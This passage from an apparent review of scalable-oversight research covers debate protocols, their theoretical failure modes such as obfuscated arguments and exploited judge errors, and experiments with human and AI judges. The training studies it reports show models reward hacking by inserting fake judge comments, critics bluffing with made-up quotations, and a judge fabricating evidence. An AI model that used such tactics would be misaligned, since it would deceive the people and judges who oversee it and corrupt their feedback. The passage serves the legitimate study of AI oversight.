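One way around the problem is to give each judge an easier task. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) considers cases where no single expert can check a whole answer, and uses labels that only rule an answer out. *FormalJudge* (2026) uses a language model to establish small facts about what an AI agent did, then a logic program to combine them into a verdict on whether the agent was deceptive. As the agents grew more capable, ordinary model judges became less accurate and this method's lead over them widened. That is encouraging for questions that depend on checkable facts, but the method doesn't help with judging whether an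 experiment is relevant, because nobody knows how to write relevance as a logical rule.

How the scheme fails depends on which part of it breaks. If people run out of useful ways to split questions, the scheme weakens gradually, until a person with several copies of the model does no better than one copy alone. The model then stops improving, and developers can notice that the combined answers are no better than the model's own.

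Even if people can split the question, the scheme can fail if they misjudge one of the parts. The tree of 121 questions, with three independent answers to each, gives the right final answer 96% of the time. That falls to 58% if judges get just one of the questions right only 60% of the time, however carefully they check the other 120. Wide disagreement of the kind Ought found would at least reveal the weak step, but judges who all make the same mistake won't disagree. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, despite a lack of evidence for it.

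In iterated amplification, the model would learn the mistaken answer and then use it to help answer harder questions. In recursive reward modelling, training would favour outputs whose flaws fall in the part that people misjudge. Bowkis and colleagues recommend that developers look for such mistakes with a form of sandwiching, but that won't reveal a mistake that the experts make too.

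## What must a judge be able to do for debate to work in theory?

In *debate*, two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, and each looks for flaws in the other's case. They narrow their disagreement until the judge has to rule on only one small point, instead of checking every part of both cases.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the simplest version of debate. Two systems, Alice and Bob, each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them gave the most true, useful information. One side's win is the other's loss, and training makes both better at winning.

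Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

The full case for either destination would be a huge tree of points and replies, and this debate followed a single path through it. That path is informative because each side had a reason to make its strongest point at every turn. If Alice had a better objection to Bali than the passport, Alice would have used it. Alice would lose by switching to Hawaii halfway through, because that would concede that Bali beats Alaska. In the same way, an amateur who can't judge any single move in a professional Go game can still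 count the score at the end and see who won.

Debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say only experiments can establish whether this holds for a given kind of question. The two systems also have to be about equally strong, since a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob can't refute. Developers can match their strength by having a model debate a copy of itself.

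### What perfect debaters could prove to a limited judge

There are 78,498 prime numbers below a million. Suppose Alice says there are 78,499. The judge can't count them, but can catch the error as follows:

1. Alice says how many primes are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. The two counts have to add up to 78,499, so at least one is wrong.
2. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, and Alice splits that half in two.
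3. After at most 20 splits, only one number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

The judge does some addition and tests one number for primality instead of a million. If Alice's total and her count at every split had been right, Bob could never have reached a number that she was wrong about. Doubling the range adds only one split, so counting the primes below 10¹⁰⁰ would take 333 splits.

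Irving and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. If the judge works alone, the judge can answer only questions that are quick to solve. If Alice can offer a solution for the judge to check, they can also settle problems in NP. Adding a reply from Bob lets them settle questions of the form

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*),

which means that Alice can make some statement *x* about the question *q* such that, whatever Bob's reply *y*, the judge *H* sides with Alice. Each further turn adds another layer. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP and, most computer scientists believe, much more. One example is finding the perfect move in a game of Go with a limit on the number of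 turns.

The judge doesn't have to read the whole debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that every problem in PSPACE can be settled by a debate in which the number of places the judge must look at in the transcript grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. For a question a million bits long, that logarithm is about 20, though the number of places may be a constant multiple of it.

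The PSPACE result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge is always right about the small question at the end of the debate. Real systems and judges don't meet these conditions.

### How one wrong judgement can decide a debate

Suppose the judge thinks 91 is prime, though it is 7 × 13. Alice can claim there are 78,499 primes below a million, one more than the true number, and always include the extra one in her count for the half that contains 91. Bob correctly challenges that half every time, the debate arrives at 91, and the judge rules for Alice. The judge may be right about every other number below a million, but Alice needs only one mistake, and winning this way would train both systems to exploit it.

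Having several people vote on the last point won't help if most of them share the mistake. Irving and colleagues worry about *belief bias*, the tendency to accept arguments whose conclusions one already believes. They suggest looking for people less prone to it, training judges, or at least finding out which kinds of question people can't judge reliably. The PSPACE result implies that above some threshold of judging skill, the debaters' ability is the only practical limit, but nobody knows whether people are above that threshold.

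The final question may also be about things the judge has never heard of. Suppose two systems argue about a proof thousands of pages long, and one says the first error is in a particular lemma. They might narrow the dispute to whether one sentence about "forgetful functors" follows from three others that both sides accept. A judge who has never studied this mathematics might still see from the form of the sentences that it does. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about relying on this, since a statement can look logical and still contain a hidden flaw.

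Some judgements also depend on weighing many pieces of evidence. One debater can summarise the evidence and the other can challenge any part of the summary. This works well if combining the evidence is as simple as addition, but Irving and colleagues aren't sure it works in general.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Bob has to know the right count of primes to pick the half with the wrong count. That's easy with unlimited computing power, but a real system may detect that an argument is wrong without being able to locate the error.

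In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates in which people argued about physics questions in front of judges who knew less physics. They found ways to stop several dishonest tactics. One such tactic is to say something vague and decide later what it meant. They countered this with *cross-examination*, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement. The copy doesn't know how the debate continued, so it can't adjust its answer to fit.

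They had no fix for obfuscated arguments. Their simplest example is about a 617-digit number called RSA-2048. A quick test shows it isn't prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. Alice claims it has no prime factors, and splits this into two claims: it has none smaller than some number *X*, and it has none larger. Bob knows at least one of these is false. But if he could reliably say which, for any *X*, he could find the factors.

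Alice can do something similar for any false claim *F*. Alice picks a statement *A* that seems 50% likely to be true, then asserts both *A* and "if *A*, then *F*". If *A* is true, the second assertion is false; otherwise the first is. Alice then splits each assertion in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, of which exactly one is false. Anyone who checks an assertion at random will find it true 99.9% of the time.

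Bob can only say that there must be an error somewhere. A dishonest Bob could say the same about a correct argument with 1,024 steps, and the judge could not easily tell the two cases apart. Correct arguments in the physics debates were long too. Some had about 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a step to favour the honest side.

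The debaters could argue about whether Alice's argument is obfuscated, but Bob's reason for thinking so might be a feeling, developed by solving many physics problems, that her approach is messy. Barnes and Christiano doubt that a debate can convey that kind of knowledge to a judge. They concluded that if debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search through or would fail only if many steps were wrong. Iterated amplification has a similar problem when someone splits a question into sub-questions that the model can't answer.

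### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposed *doubly-efficient debate*, in which every step of an argument has to be small enough for a person to judge. If the argument is short enough, Alice can write all of it down. Bob reads it and names a step that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If a model had drafted a long contract, a person might need to judge only a few sentences of it.

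An honest debater needs only slightly more computing power than it takes to work through the argument once, even if a dishonest opponent has unlimited power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. Obfuscation doesn't work because the honest debater can go through every step and predict how a person would judge it.

The protocol can also handle questions on which people disagree. Suppose a system reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and has to leave out studies with clear flaws. Alice says that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in a certain study. If Bob challenges this, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%. If Bob doesn't challenge it, the protocol draws a random number to decide whether to treat the study as flawed. Alice and Bob each supply half of the randomness,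 so neither can choose the outcome. The original debate protocol couldn't handle chance this way, because Alice could pick a series of events that were each plausible but very unlikely to happen together.

Small errors in these percentages can add up, so the theorem assumes a limit on how much they can change the final result. If shifting every probability by up to 1 percentage point can shift the result by at most *K* points, the number of human judgements needed grows with *K*² and doesn't depend on the length of the argument. Even with *K* = 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million judgements of the disputed step, because the raters' percentage has to match Alice's to within about a sixth of a point. Better constants may be possible, and a machine-checked version of the proof uses different ones. When people's judgements aren't random, a small, fixed number of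 them is enough.

The bigger restriction is that Alice must be able to write an argument that people could check from beginning to end, given enough time. Barnes and Christiano thought experts are often right to be confident about things they could never support with such an argument.

### Putting a probability on every step

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes *prover–estimator debate*, in which Alice splits a claim into sub-claims and Bob says how likely each one is to be true, without having to find the error. Alice then chooses a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and they debate that sub-claim in the same way.

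Bob can assign each of the 1,024 assertions a probability of 99.9%, which allows for one false assertion, enough to invalidate the argument. Alice can win only by showing that one of Bob's probabilities is wrong, but Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either. If neither can find it, Bob wins. Bob also needs only somewhat more computing power than Alice, because it can work out suitable probabilities by repeatedly playing Alice against itself.

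But if Alice presents a correct argument with 1,024 steps, all of which have to be true, Bob can give the same probabilities. The difference between 99.9% and 100% is too small for Alice to prove, so the correct argument loses too. The theorem's guarantee that an honest Alice can win therefore holds only if she can find a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities of the sub-claims change slightly. In code review, a stable argument might be a set of tests that makes it likely that the code works even if Bob isn't fully convinced by any one test.

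Without stability, Bob can still defeat wrong arguments, so the protocol is safe but less useful. An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem false, and three of the co-authors found and fixed the error. The current version, from July 2026, limits changes to each sub-claim's overall probability, whereas the early version limited changes to its probability given the other sub-claims.

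The protocol also has two weaknesses that doubly-efficient debate doesn't. Bob wins only on average over many questions, so Alice could still get away with a few wrong answers. And Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, so Bob has to adapt whenever training changes Alice.

### Ruling out fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a protocol that removes both weaknesses. It works for the same class of problems, gives guarantees for each individual question, and makes honesty each side's best strategy whatever the other side does.

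Suppose everyone agrees to accept a claim if a majority of the 99 published papers on it are sound and support it. Alice lists 66 papers that she says qualify. If the claim doesn't have majority support, at most 49 papers qualify, so at least 17 of Alice's 66 entries are false. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a false one, even if he knows nothing about the papers. If Alice lists only 50, a single false entry is enough to change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it.

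| Papers Alice lists | False entries if there is no majority | Chance that a random check finds one | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | at least 50 | 51% | 2.0 |
| 66 | at least 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 55 | at least 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 50 | at least 1 | 2% | 50 |

The *sensitivity* in the last column is 1 divided by the chance of finding a false entry. If some sub-claims matter more than others, Bob weights them so that any set of errors big enough to change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. He picks sub-claims with probabilities in proportion to their weights, and the sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. With 66 papers, each has a weight of 1/17, so the sensitivity is 66/17, or about 3.9.

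The debate has a limit *ρ* on sensitivity, and Alice loses immediately if she presents an argument that exceeds it. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim, Alice splits it, and after *d* levels a person judges the remaining sub-claim. If Alice's original answer was wrong, each level has at least a 1 in *ρ* chance of leading to another false sub-claim, so the chance of catching Alice is at least 1/*ρᵈ*.

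With a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64. If each claim splits into 99 sub-claims, the tree has 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom. Even so, 191 debates, each ending in one human judgement, would catch a wrong answer at least 95% of the time. Doubly-efficient debate would need fewer human judgements here, but the debaters would have to work through all 970,299 claims. The new protocol saves nothing on an argument where all 99 sub-claims have to be true at every level, because its sensitivity is 99.

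An honest Alice still has to answer every sub-claim correctly and find an argument that isn't too sensitive. Bob's job is much easier than in the original protocol because he only has to understand how the argument fits together, without knowing which parts are false.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a *black box*, meaning that the systems can ask what a person would say about a question but can't use knowledge of how the person decides. This holds even if an honest Bob and the judge work together and see the whole tree. If every level has a sensitivity of at least *ρ*, and the questions at the bottom are all different, Bob and the judge have to consult human judgement at least (1 − 2*ε*)*ρᵈ* times to be right with a probability of at least 1 − *ε*. For 95% reliability in the example, that is at least 58 times. A checker who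 asks fewer questions will probably miss some small set of answers that would change the conclusion.

The limit applies however clever the debaters are, so using debate to settle more fragile arguments requires an assumption about human judgement beyond the answers people give. Some results in complexity theory get around similar limits by using the code of the computation being checked. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could read the code of human judgement, but they leave open whether a weaker assumption would help.

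### Learning from a judge who makes mistakes

The theorems about doubly-efficient debate and its successors don't cover a judge who makes factual mistakes, such as thinking 91 is prime. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that formal work on debate treats human judgements as defining what is correct. Doubly-efficient debate allows for disagreement between raters, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what happens if the judge answers some of the questions wrongly.

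*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, November 2026) studies this as a learning problem. The debaters don't know at first how the judge decides. In each round they receive a question, propose an answer, debate it and see the verdict, but they never see the right answer. Suppose that with a perfect judge, the best strategy would make at most *d* wrong proposals while learning. If *k* verdicts are wrong, then on some problems every strategy makes a number of wrong proposals proportional to *dk*. Lechner and colleagues also found a strategy that makes at most 16*dk* on average.

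Errors have much less effect on a system that learns from ordinary labels. With *k* wrong labels, it can limit its mistakes to about *k* plus some smaller terms, so over time its error rate approaches that of the labels. Suppose *d* is 10 and 100 out of 10,000 verdicts or labels are wrong. Ignoring constant factors, learning from labels would lead to about 140 mistakes, and learning from debates could lead to 1,000. Wrong verdicts in 1% of debates could therefore make about 10% of the answers wrong.

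One of their examples helps explain why. Each question has four possible debates, one of which misleads the judge, but the debaters don't know which one. The judge still counts as perfect, because the side with the right answer always has an argument that no reply can defeat. Debaters who haven't found that argument see a correct verdict 75% of the time, which is enough to learn from. If a third of the verdicts are wrong whatever the debaters say, the share of correct verdicts falls to two-thirds of 75%, or 50%. That is no better than a coin flip, so the debaters will get about half of their answers wrong.

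These are worst cases, and real mistakes may do less damage. Lechner and colleagues proved the limits for debaters who cooperate to find the right answer. They also constructed a problem where cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, but opponents who each minimise their own worst-case losses can get half the answers wrong. They suggest that training systems to cooperate deserves more attention. Irving and colleagues had considered rewarding both debaters for honesty, but they worried that the two systems could agree on consistent lies, because nobody can define honesty in advance.

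### Steering a judge with true statements

A debater can influence the judge even if every statement is true and the verdict is right. In the holiday example, Bob could support Bali with accurate facts that all make one airline look good. The judge would choose the right destination but end up with a skewed view of airlines.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) measures how much a debater in doubly-efficient debate could reveal to the judge about a hidden matter unrelated to the question. The debater, Alice, has to report how people would judge each step, but the protocol accepts small inaccuracies, so she can shade the numbers slightly without a greater risk of losing. Halving the shading cuts the information per round to about a quarter, so tiny biases reveal very little at a time. But the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so these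 small leaks can add up over a long debate.

As a partial remedy, they propose checking Alice's reports over several rounds together, so that a persistent lean in one direction stands out. This takes more work from the judge and only limits the kind of shading they studied. It doesn't stop a debater from choosing which true things to mention. The theorems guarantee a correct verdict but don't cover what else the judge comes to believe.

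### Checking a single system

All of these protocols need an opponent that tries to expose lies. If both systems try to get the judge to accept the same wrong answer, neither will object. Some researchers have therefore looked for ways to check a single system.

In Zhang and colleagues' protocol, a person questions one system and carries out small checks. They accept the claim once enough checks have passed and reject it as soon as one fails. Suppose a conference schedule has to meet 20 requirements and breaks one of them. A random check finds the problem 5% of the time, so the organiser needs 59 checks to have a 95% chance of finding it. But each check is also a chance to reject a good schedule by mistake. If the organiser does each check correctly 99% of the time, a good schedule passes all 59 only about 55% of the time. With 99.9% accuracy, it passes about 94% of the time.

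*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) relies on developers being able to save a model's state and return to it. The system works out an answer to every human judgement its task involves. The judge asks about one of these answers, *rewinds* the system to the saved state and asks about another. The system has no memory of the earlier question, so it can't adjust what it says to fit what the judge has already heard.

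The protocol works only if the final result is robust, meaning that it stays the same when a small share of the answers change. If a wrong result requires more than 1% of the answers to be wrong, about 300 random checks will find a wrong answer 95% of the time. Guan and colleagues tested this with an image classifier in place of a human judge. The protocol needed a median of about 76 judgements, though the largest computation involved 67 million, and the chance of accepting a wrong result was below one in a trillion. So few checks can give that much assurance only if a wrong result requires roughly three in ten answers to be wrong.

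Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, explain that efficient checking is impossible for arbitrary tasks that rely on outside judgements, so every protocol needs an extra assumption. Debate assumes an honest opponent, and rewinding assumes a robust result. They propose instead that whoever makes a judgement sign it digitally, which stops a system from inventing judgements, although a signed judgement can still be wrong.

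### Which broken assumptions cause outright failure

Every version of debate can fail completely if the judge gets the last small question wrong or the opponent stays silent. Most of the protocols also have their own weak point.

| Protocol | What has to be true | What happens if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Original debate | The honest debater can work out where the flaw is | An obfuscated argument wins, though nearly every step is true |
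| Doubly-efficient debate | The honest debater can predict how people would judge each step | A false step passes because nobody challenges it |
| Prover–estimator debate | Bob has adapted to Alice's current strategy | Alice wins with wrong arguments that Bob could have defeated |
| Sensitivity-limited debate | The agreed rule for combining sub-claims is right | Every sub-claim is true, but the conclusion is false |
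| Rewinding | The system has no memory outside the saved state, and the result is robust | The system adapts its lies to earlier questions, or a few wrong answers escape the checks |

In the example with 99 papers, the rule about majorities could be wrong because researchers rarely publish studies that find no effect. Most of the published papers could then be sound and support the claim, and Bob would have nothing to object to.

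A shortage of stable arguments is less dangerous. It would make the newer debate protocols reject more and more correct answers, which developers could notice by including some questions with known answers. The systems would gradually become less useful, but they wouldn't win more often with lies.

Irving and colleagues suggest asking judges for their opinion after each statement. If a judge's view is still changing at the end, the debate hasn't settled the question. But the judge who believes that 91 is prime would rule confidently for Alice.

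## Does debate help weak judges in experiments?

Experiments can test how well debate works with real models and people, who may not meet the theorems' assumptions. However, the debates in these experiments are much shorter than those in the theory. Most experiments compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge hears no opponent.

In early experiments, how much debate helped depended on whether the judge lacked information or skill. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that judges who couldn't see the text being debated were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Khan and colleagues got similar results in 2024 with language models as debaters, and judges did better as the debaters became more persuasive. The same year, Kenton and colleagues tested mathematics, coding and logic tasks in which the judge saw everything the debaters saw but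 was less skilled. Debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy on these tasks, and it didn't consistently beat asking the judge to answer directly. Elasky and colleagues conclude that some of the earlier gains came from debaters finding evidence for the judge, not from the judge checking answers better.

Consultancy was also an easy baseline to beat. Experimenters often told the consultant which answer to defend, and half the time it was the wrong one. A judge that believes the consultant 90% of the time, whichever answer it defends, will be right only 50% of the time. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this research, describes an AI judge that believed the consultant about that often. A follow-up, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), used a better-calibrated judge and trained a model to win debates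 against itself. The training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while stronger consultants did not significantly improve it.

### When the critic is better than the judge

Elasky and colleagues designed a harder test for debate. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed solution, and no model had to defend an assigned answer. The proposer wrote the solution and then debated it with the critic for two rounds before the weaker judge ruled. In the consultancy version, the proposer argued alone. The tasks were 976 competition programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one.

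They scored judges by *macro-F1*, which stops a judge from doing well just by approving everything. The F1 score for right answers is

2 × right answers accepted / (2 × right answers accepted + all mistaken verdicts).

The score for wrong answers is calculated the same way, but it counts wrong answers rejected instead of right answers accepted. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. The table shows an example from one pairing, in which Qwen3.5-122B debated programming problems and the smaller Qwen3.5-35B judged.

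| Per 1,000 answers | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | 702 | 703 |
| Right, rejected | 35 | 34 |
| Wrong, accepted | 160 | 87 |
| Wrong, rejected | 103 | 176 |
| Accuracy | 80.5% | 87.9% |
| Macro-F1 | 70% | 83% |

A judge that approved every answer would have a macro-F1 of only 42%. Nearly all of debate's benefit in this pairing comes from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers.

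Debate helped in three of the five pairings. The third column below, calculated from the published error counts, gives the gap in macro-F1 between the critic and a judge who saw only the answer.

| Debater and judge | Task | Critic–judge gap | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 19 points | 14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 16 points | 14.0 points |
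| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 12 points | 15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | none | 1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 1 point | −0.2 points |

The last two results make a gain of more than about 3 to 5 points unlikely, though they don't prove that debate had no effect. Every debater had a generator–verifier gap, so that gap doesn't explain why only some pairings succeeded. The unsuccessful pairings lacked a critic that could see more than the judge could.

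The judge also has to check what the critic says. In the three successful pairings, judges did some checking of their own in 78–100% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. In the other two, judges checked less once a critic had spoken. The gpt-oss judge's rate fell from 67–82% in consultancy to 16–31% in debate. In one case, a program gave the wrong output when the input was zero, and the critic pointed to that input. The judge replied with a table falsely claiming that the program handled zero separately, and approved the program with 99% confidence. Another AI model counted how often judges checked, and no human verified its counts, but modest counting errors wouldn't explain such a large drop.

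Five pairings can be divided into three successes and two failures in only ten ways, so an irrelevant trait that divides them three to two would match the results by chance one time in ten. The researchers also considered several traits. In addition, the successful pairings had the most capable models overall.

A follow-up gives better evidence because it directly changed the gap between the debaters and the judge. When the researchers kept the Qwen3.5-122B debates but made Qwen3.5-122B the judge as well, debate's gain fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The stronger judge did much better than the weaker one without a debate, but no better with one. Part of the original gain came from the judge's instructions, which made the weaker judge too suspicious of a proposer arguing alone. With simpler instructions, the weaker judge's gain from debate was 7.3 points.

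Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate 94–99% of the time, so the experiment mostly tested single critiques. Adding a second consultant didn't help either, so the benefit doesn't seem to come just from more text or computation. The critic was free to agree with the proposer, which made it more like a second reviewer than the opponent that debate theory assumes.

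### Human judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on little-known scientific and technological developments. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, for example about the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised the share who chose the true statement from 41% to 58%. With a consultant, that share went from 51% to 49%.

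The improvement within the debate group is statistically significant, but the comparison with consultancy is less convincing. The final scores come from only about 90 people in one group and 80 in the other, so a difference of nine points could easily be due to chance. The debate group also started ten points lower, which left it more room to improve.

AI judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that could be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks. The larger AI judges probably knew most of the facts from their training, so they had little to gain from debate and could still be persuaded to give up right answers. This would also explain why debate had worked so well when the judge couldn't see the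 text being debated.

Combining several people's verdicts, with more weight on confident ones, raised accuracy after a debate to 65%. Confidence was informative but far from reliable, since people who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were still wrong a quarter of the time. Increasing the number of AI judges from three to seven made no significant difference. When panels of identical models discussed their verdicts, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

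People are also open to rhetorical tricks. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) generated debates about detective stories in which one side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They rewrote one side's speeches to include logical fallacies, unnecessary jargon or padding, or to fix the reader's attention on an early piece of information. Among 369 participants, the tricks moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

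The size of this effect is hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge, which probably makes the tricks look stronger than they are on average. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never pointed out the trick. A trained opponent might do so, but trained debaters might also find much better tricks than the four Liu and colleagues chose.

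### Training a model to win debates

Most of these experiments used debaters without training them further. But Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, and training gives a debater thousands of chances to learn what persuades a particular judge.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind, tests whether debate makes the judge easier or harder to exploit. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge replaces human raters. The researchers trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. The model played both Alice, who solved the problem, and Bob, who criticised Alice's solution. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed the same throughout. It voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right, and if six votes favoured Alice, Alice got a reward of 0.75 and Bob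 got 0.25. The researchers had the right answers but didn't use them to train the debaters.

Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% without a critic and 74.7% with one. Training directly on the right answers reached 77.3%. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on the right answers. This percentage is called the *performance gap recovered*.

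A gain of two points is small, and a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training to catch the peak. The more useful result is that, after that peak, training with a critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy near its highest level. With no critic, Alice learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or Bob, and about 90% of solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, its verdicts became less accurate, and Alice's rewards kept rising while Alice's accuracy fell.

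The comparison has limitations. It combines three training runs without a critic and four with one, and the researchers acknowledge that their statistics are overconfident because they treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. Debate training also used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems, so slower learning could explain some of the delay in reward hacking.

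The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, reward hacking began sooner. A critique helped, and letting Alice write a rebuttal helped more, raising accuracy almost to the level the normal judge reached with a critique alone. Rebuttals had not helped the normal judge.

Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals even with weak judges, but their critics hadn't trained against those judges. In the DeepMind experiment, Bob learned to bluff the weakened judge by making up quotations and claiming that Alice had misread the question. Rebuttals are more useful when they have a bluff to answer. Alice's replies weren't good examples of honest argument either, since she learned to write in capital letters and make accusations against Bob.

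Debate worked only after the researchers restricted the critic. In early trials without a word limit, Bob, the critic, wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this but made subtle errors harder to explain. The researchers think debaters will learn to exploit current judges unless developers restrict the debaters in some way.

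Bob became reasonably good at telling whether solutions were right when trained on true labels, but made slow progress when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge was too inconsistent to learn from or changed its verdict too rarely. A critic that spots errors better than the judge is useful only if it can get the judge to act on what it finds.

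Two simpler remedies led to faster reward hacking. One showed the judge two solutions and asked which was better, much as in preference training. The other asked Alice to write solutions as short numbered steps. Debate did cope with one mild form of bad behaviour, in which the researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Training soon taught the model to ignore the instruction, since solving the problem was an easier way to win. A model that had learned to deceive during earlier training would be a harder test.

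### Why another experiment trained critics to bluff

Wells and colleagues (2026) got a less reassuring result in another training experiment, which trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics problems with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. With this judge, the solver's accuracy rose to a level between those reached by training without a critic and training on true labels. But the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language. In a version with more turns, the critic first agreed that the solution was right and then attacked it in its final statement, when the solver could no longer reply.

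The solver improved even though the judge got worse, which can happen if right solutions still earn more reward than wrong ones. Suppose 80% of solutions are right, and the judge at first accepts 90% of right solutions and 40% of wrong ones. After the critic learns to bluff, the judge accepts only 30% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. Its accuracy has fallen from 84% to 43%, but the solver is still more likely to be rewarded for a right solution than for a wrong one. Someone who looked only at the solver's accuracy would miss the judge's decline, while the judge's accuracy alone might suggest that training had failed.

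*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* attributes the difference mainly to the difficulty of the problems. The model that Wells and colleagues used could already solve most of their problems, so they limited how much it could write, to leave room for improvement. The easy problems probably affected the critic too. If most solutions are right, a critic rewarded only for rejections has few real flaws to report and has to invent some to win.

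The length of critiques probably also mattered. Wells and colleagues allowed up to 768 tokens per turn, several times the DeepMind limits, and the DeepMind critic also dominated the game when it had no word limit. The judge Wells and colleagues used was also a small, older model. The critic's incentive to object to everything and its having the last word can't fully explain the difference, because the DeepMind critic had the same incentive and also had the last word when there was no rebuttal. The two experiments disagree less than their headline results suggest, since in both, solvers improved and critics bluffed when the rules or the judge allowed it.

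In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment question whether the critic needs training at all. They used selection as a cheap substitute for training. For each of 28 questions, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. Each question took over 50,000 model calls and cost about $500. A weaker model scored the results. The researchers imitated training the solver by picking the highest-scoring of 10 or 20 solutions, and imitated training the critic by picking the most damaging critique.

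Selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised accuracy by about 20 points on grid puzzles but lowered it on programming problems. Adding a critic generally improved accuracy, but selecting the most damaging critiques made no clear difference overall. Rebuttals helped with programming and puzzles but hurt on proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. Giving the solver more time to think worked better on those proofs.

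According to a follow-up analysis in the comments, much of the apparent gain from competition could come from averaging several critiques. In that analysis, a solution's mean score across several ordinary critiques was steadier than its score from one, and choosing the harshest critique added little more in most cases.

The DeepMind researchers found the opposite in preliminary trials, where critics that didn't train alongside Alice were no better than having no critic. One plausible reason is that selection can only pick from solutions the original model already writes, while a solver in a long training run can learn new ways to get past a critic that never changes. Arcadia Alignment also points out that trained critics might become useful only under stronger optimisation or on harder questions. Its debaters couldn't reason privately before writing, so critics sometimes raised several false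 objections before finding a real flaw, and by then the judge had reason to distrust them.

### Tasks without an answer key

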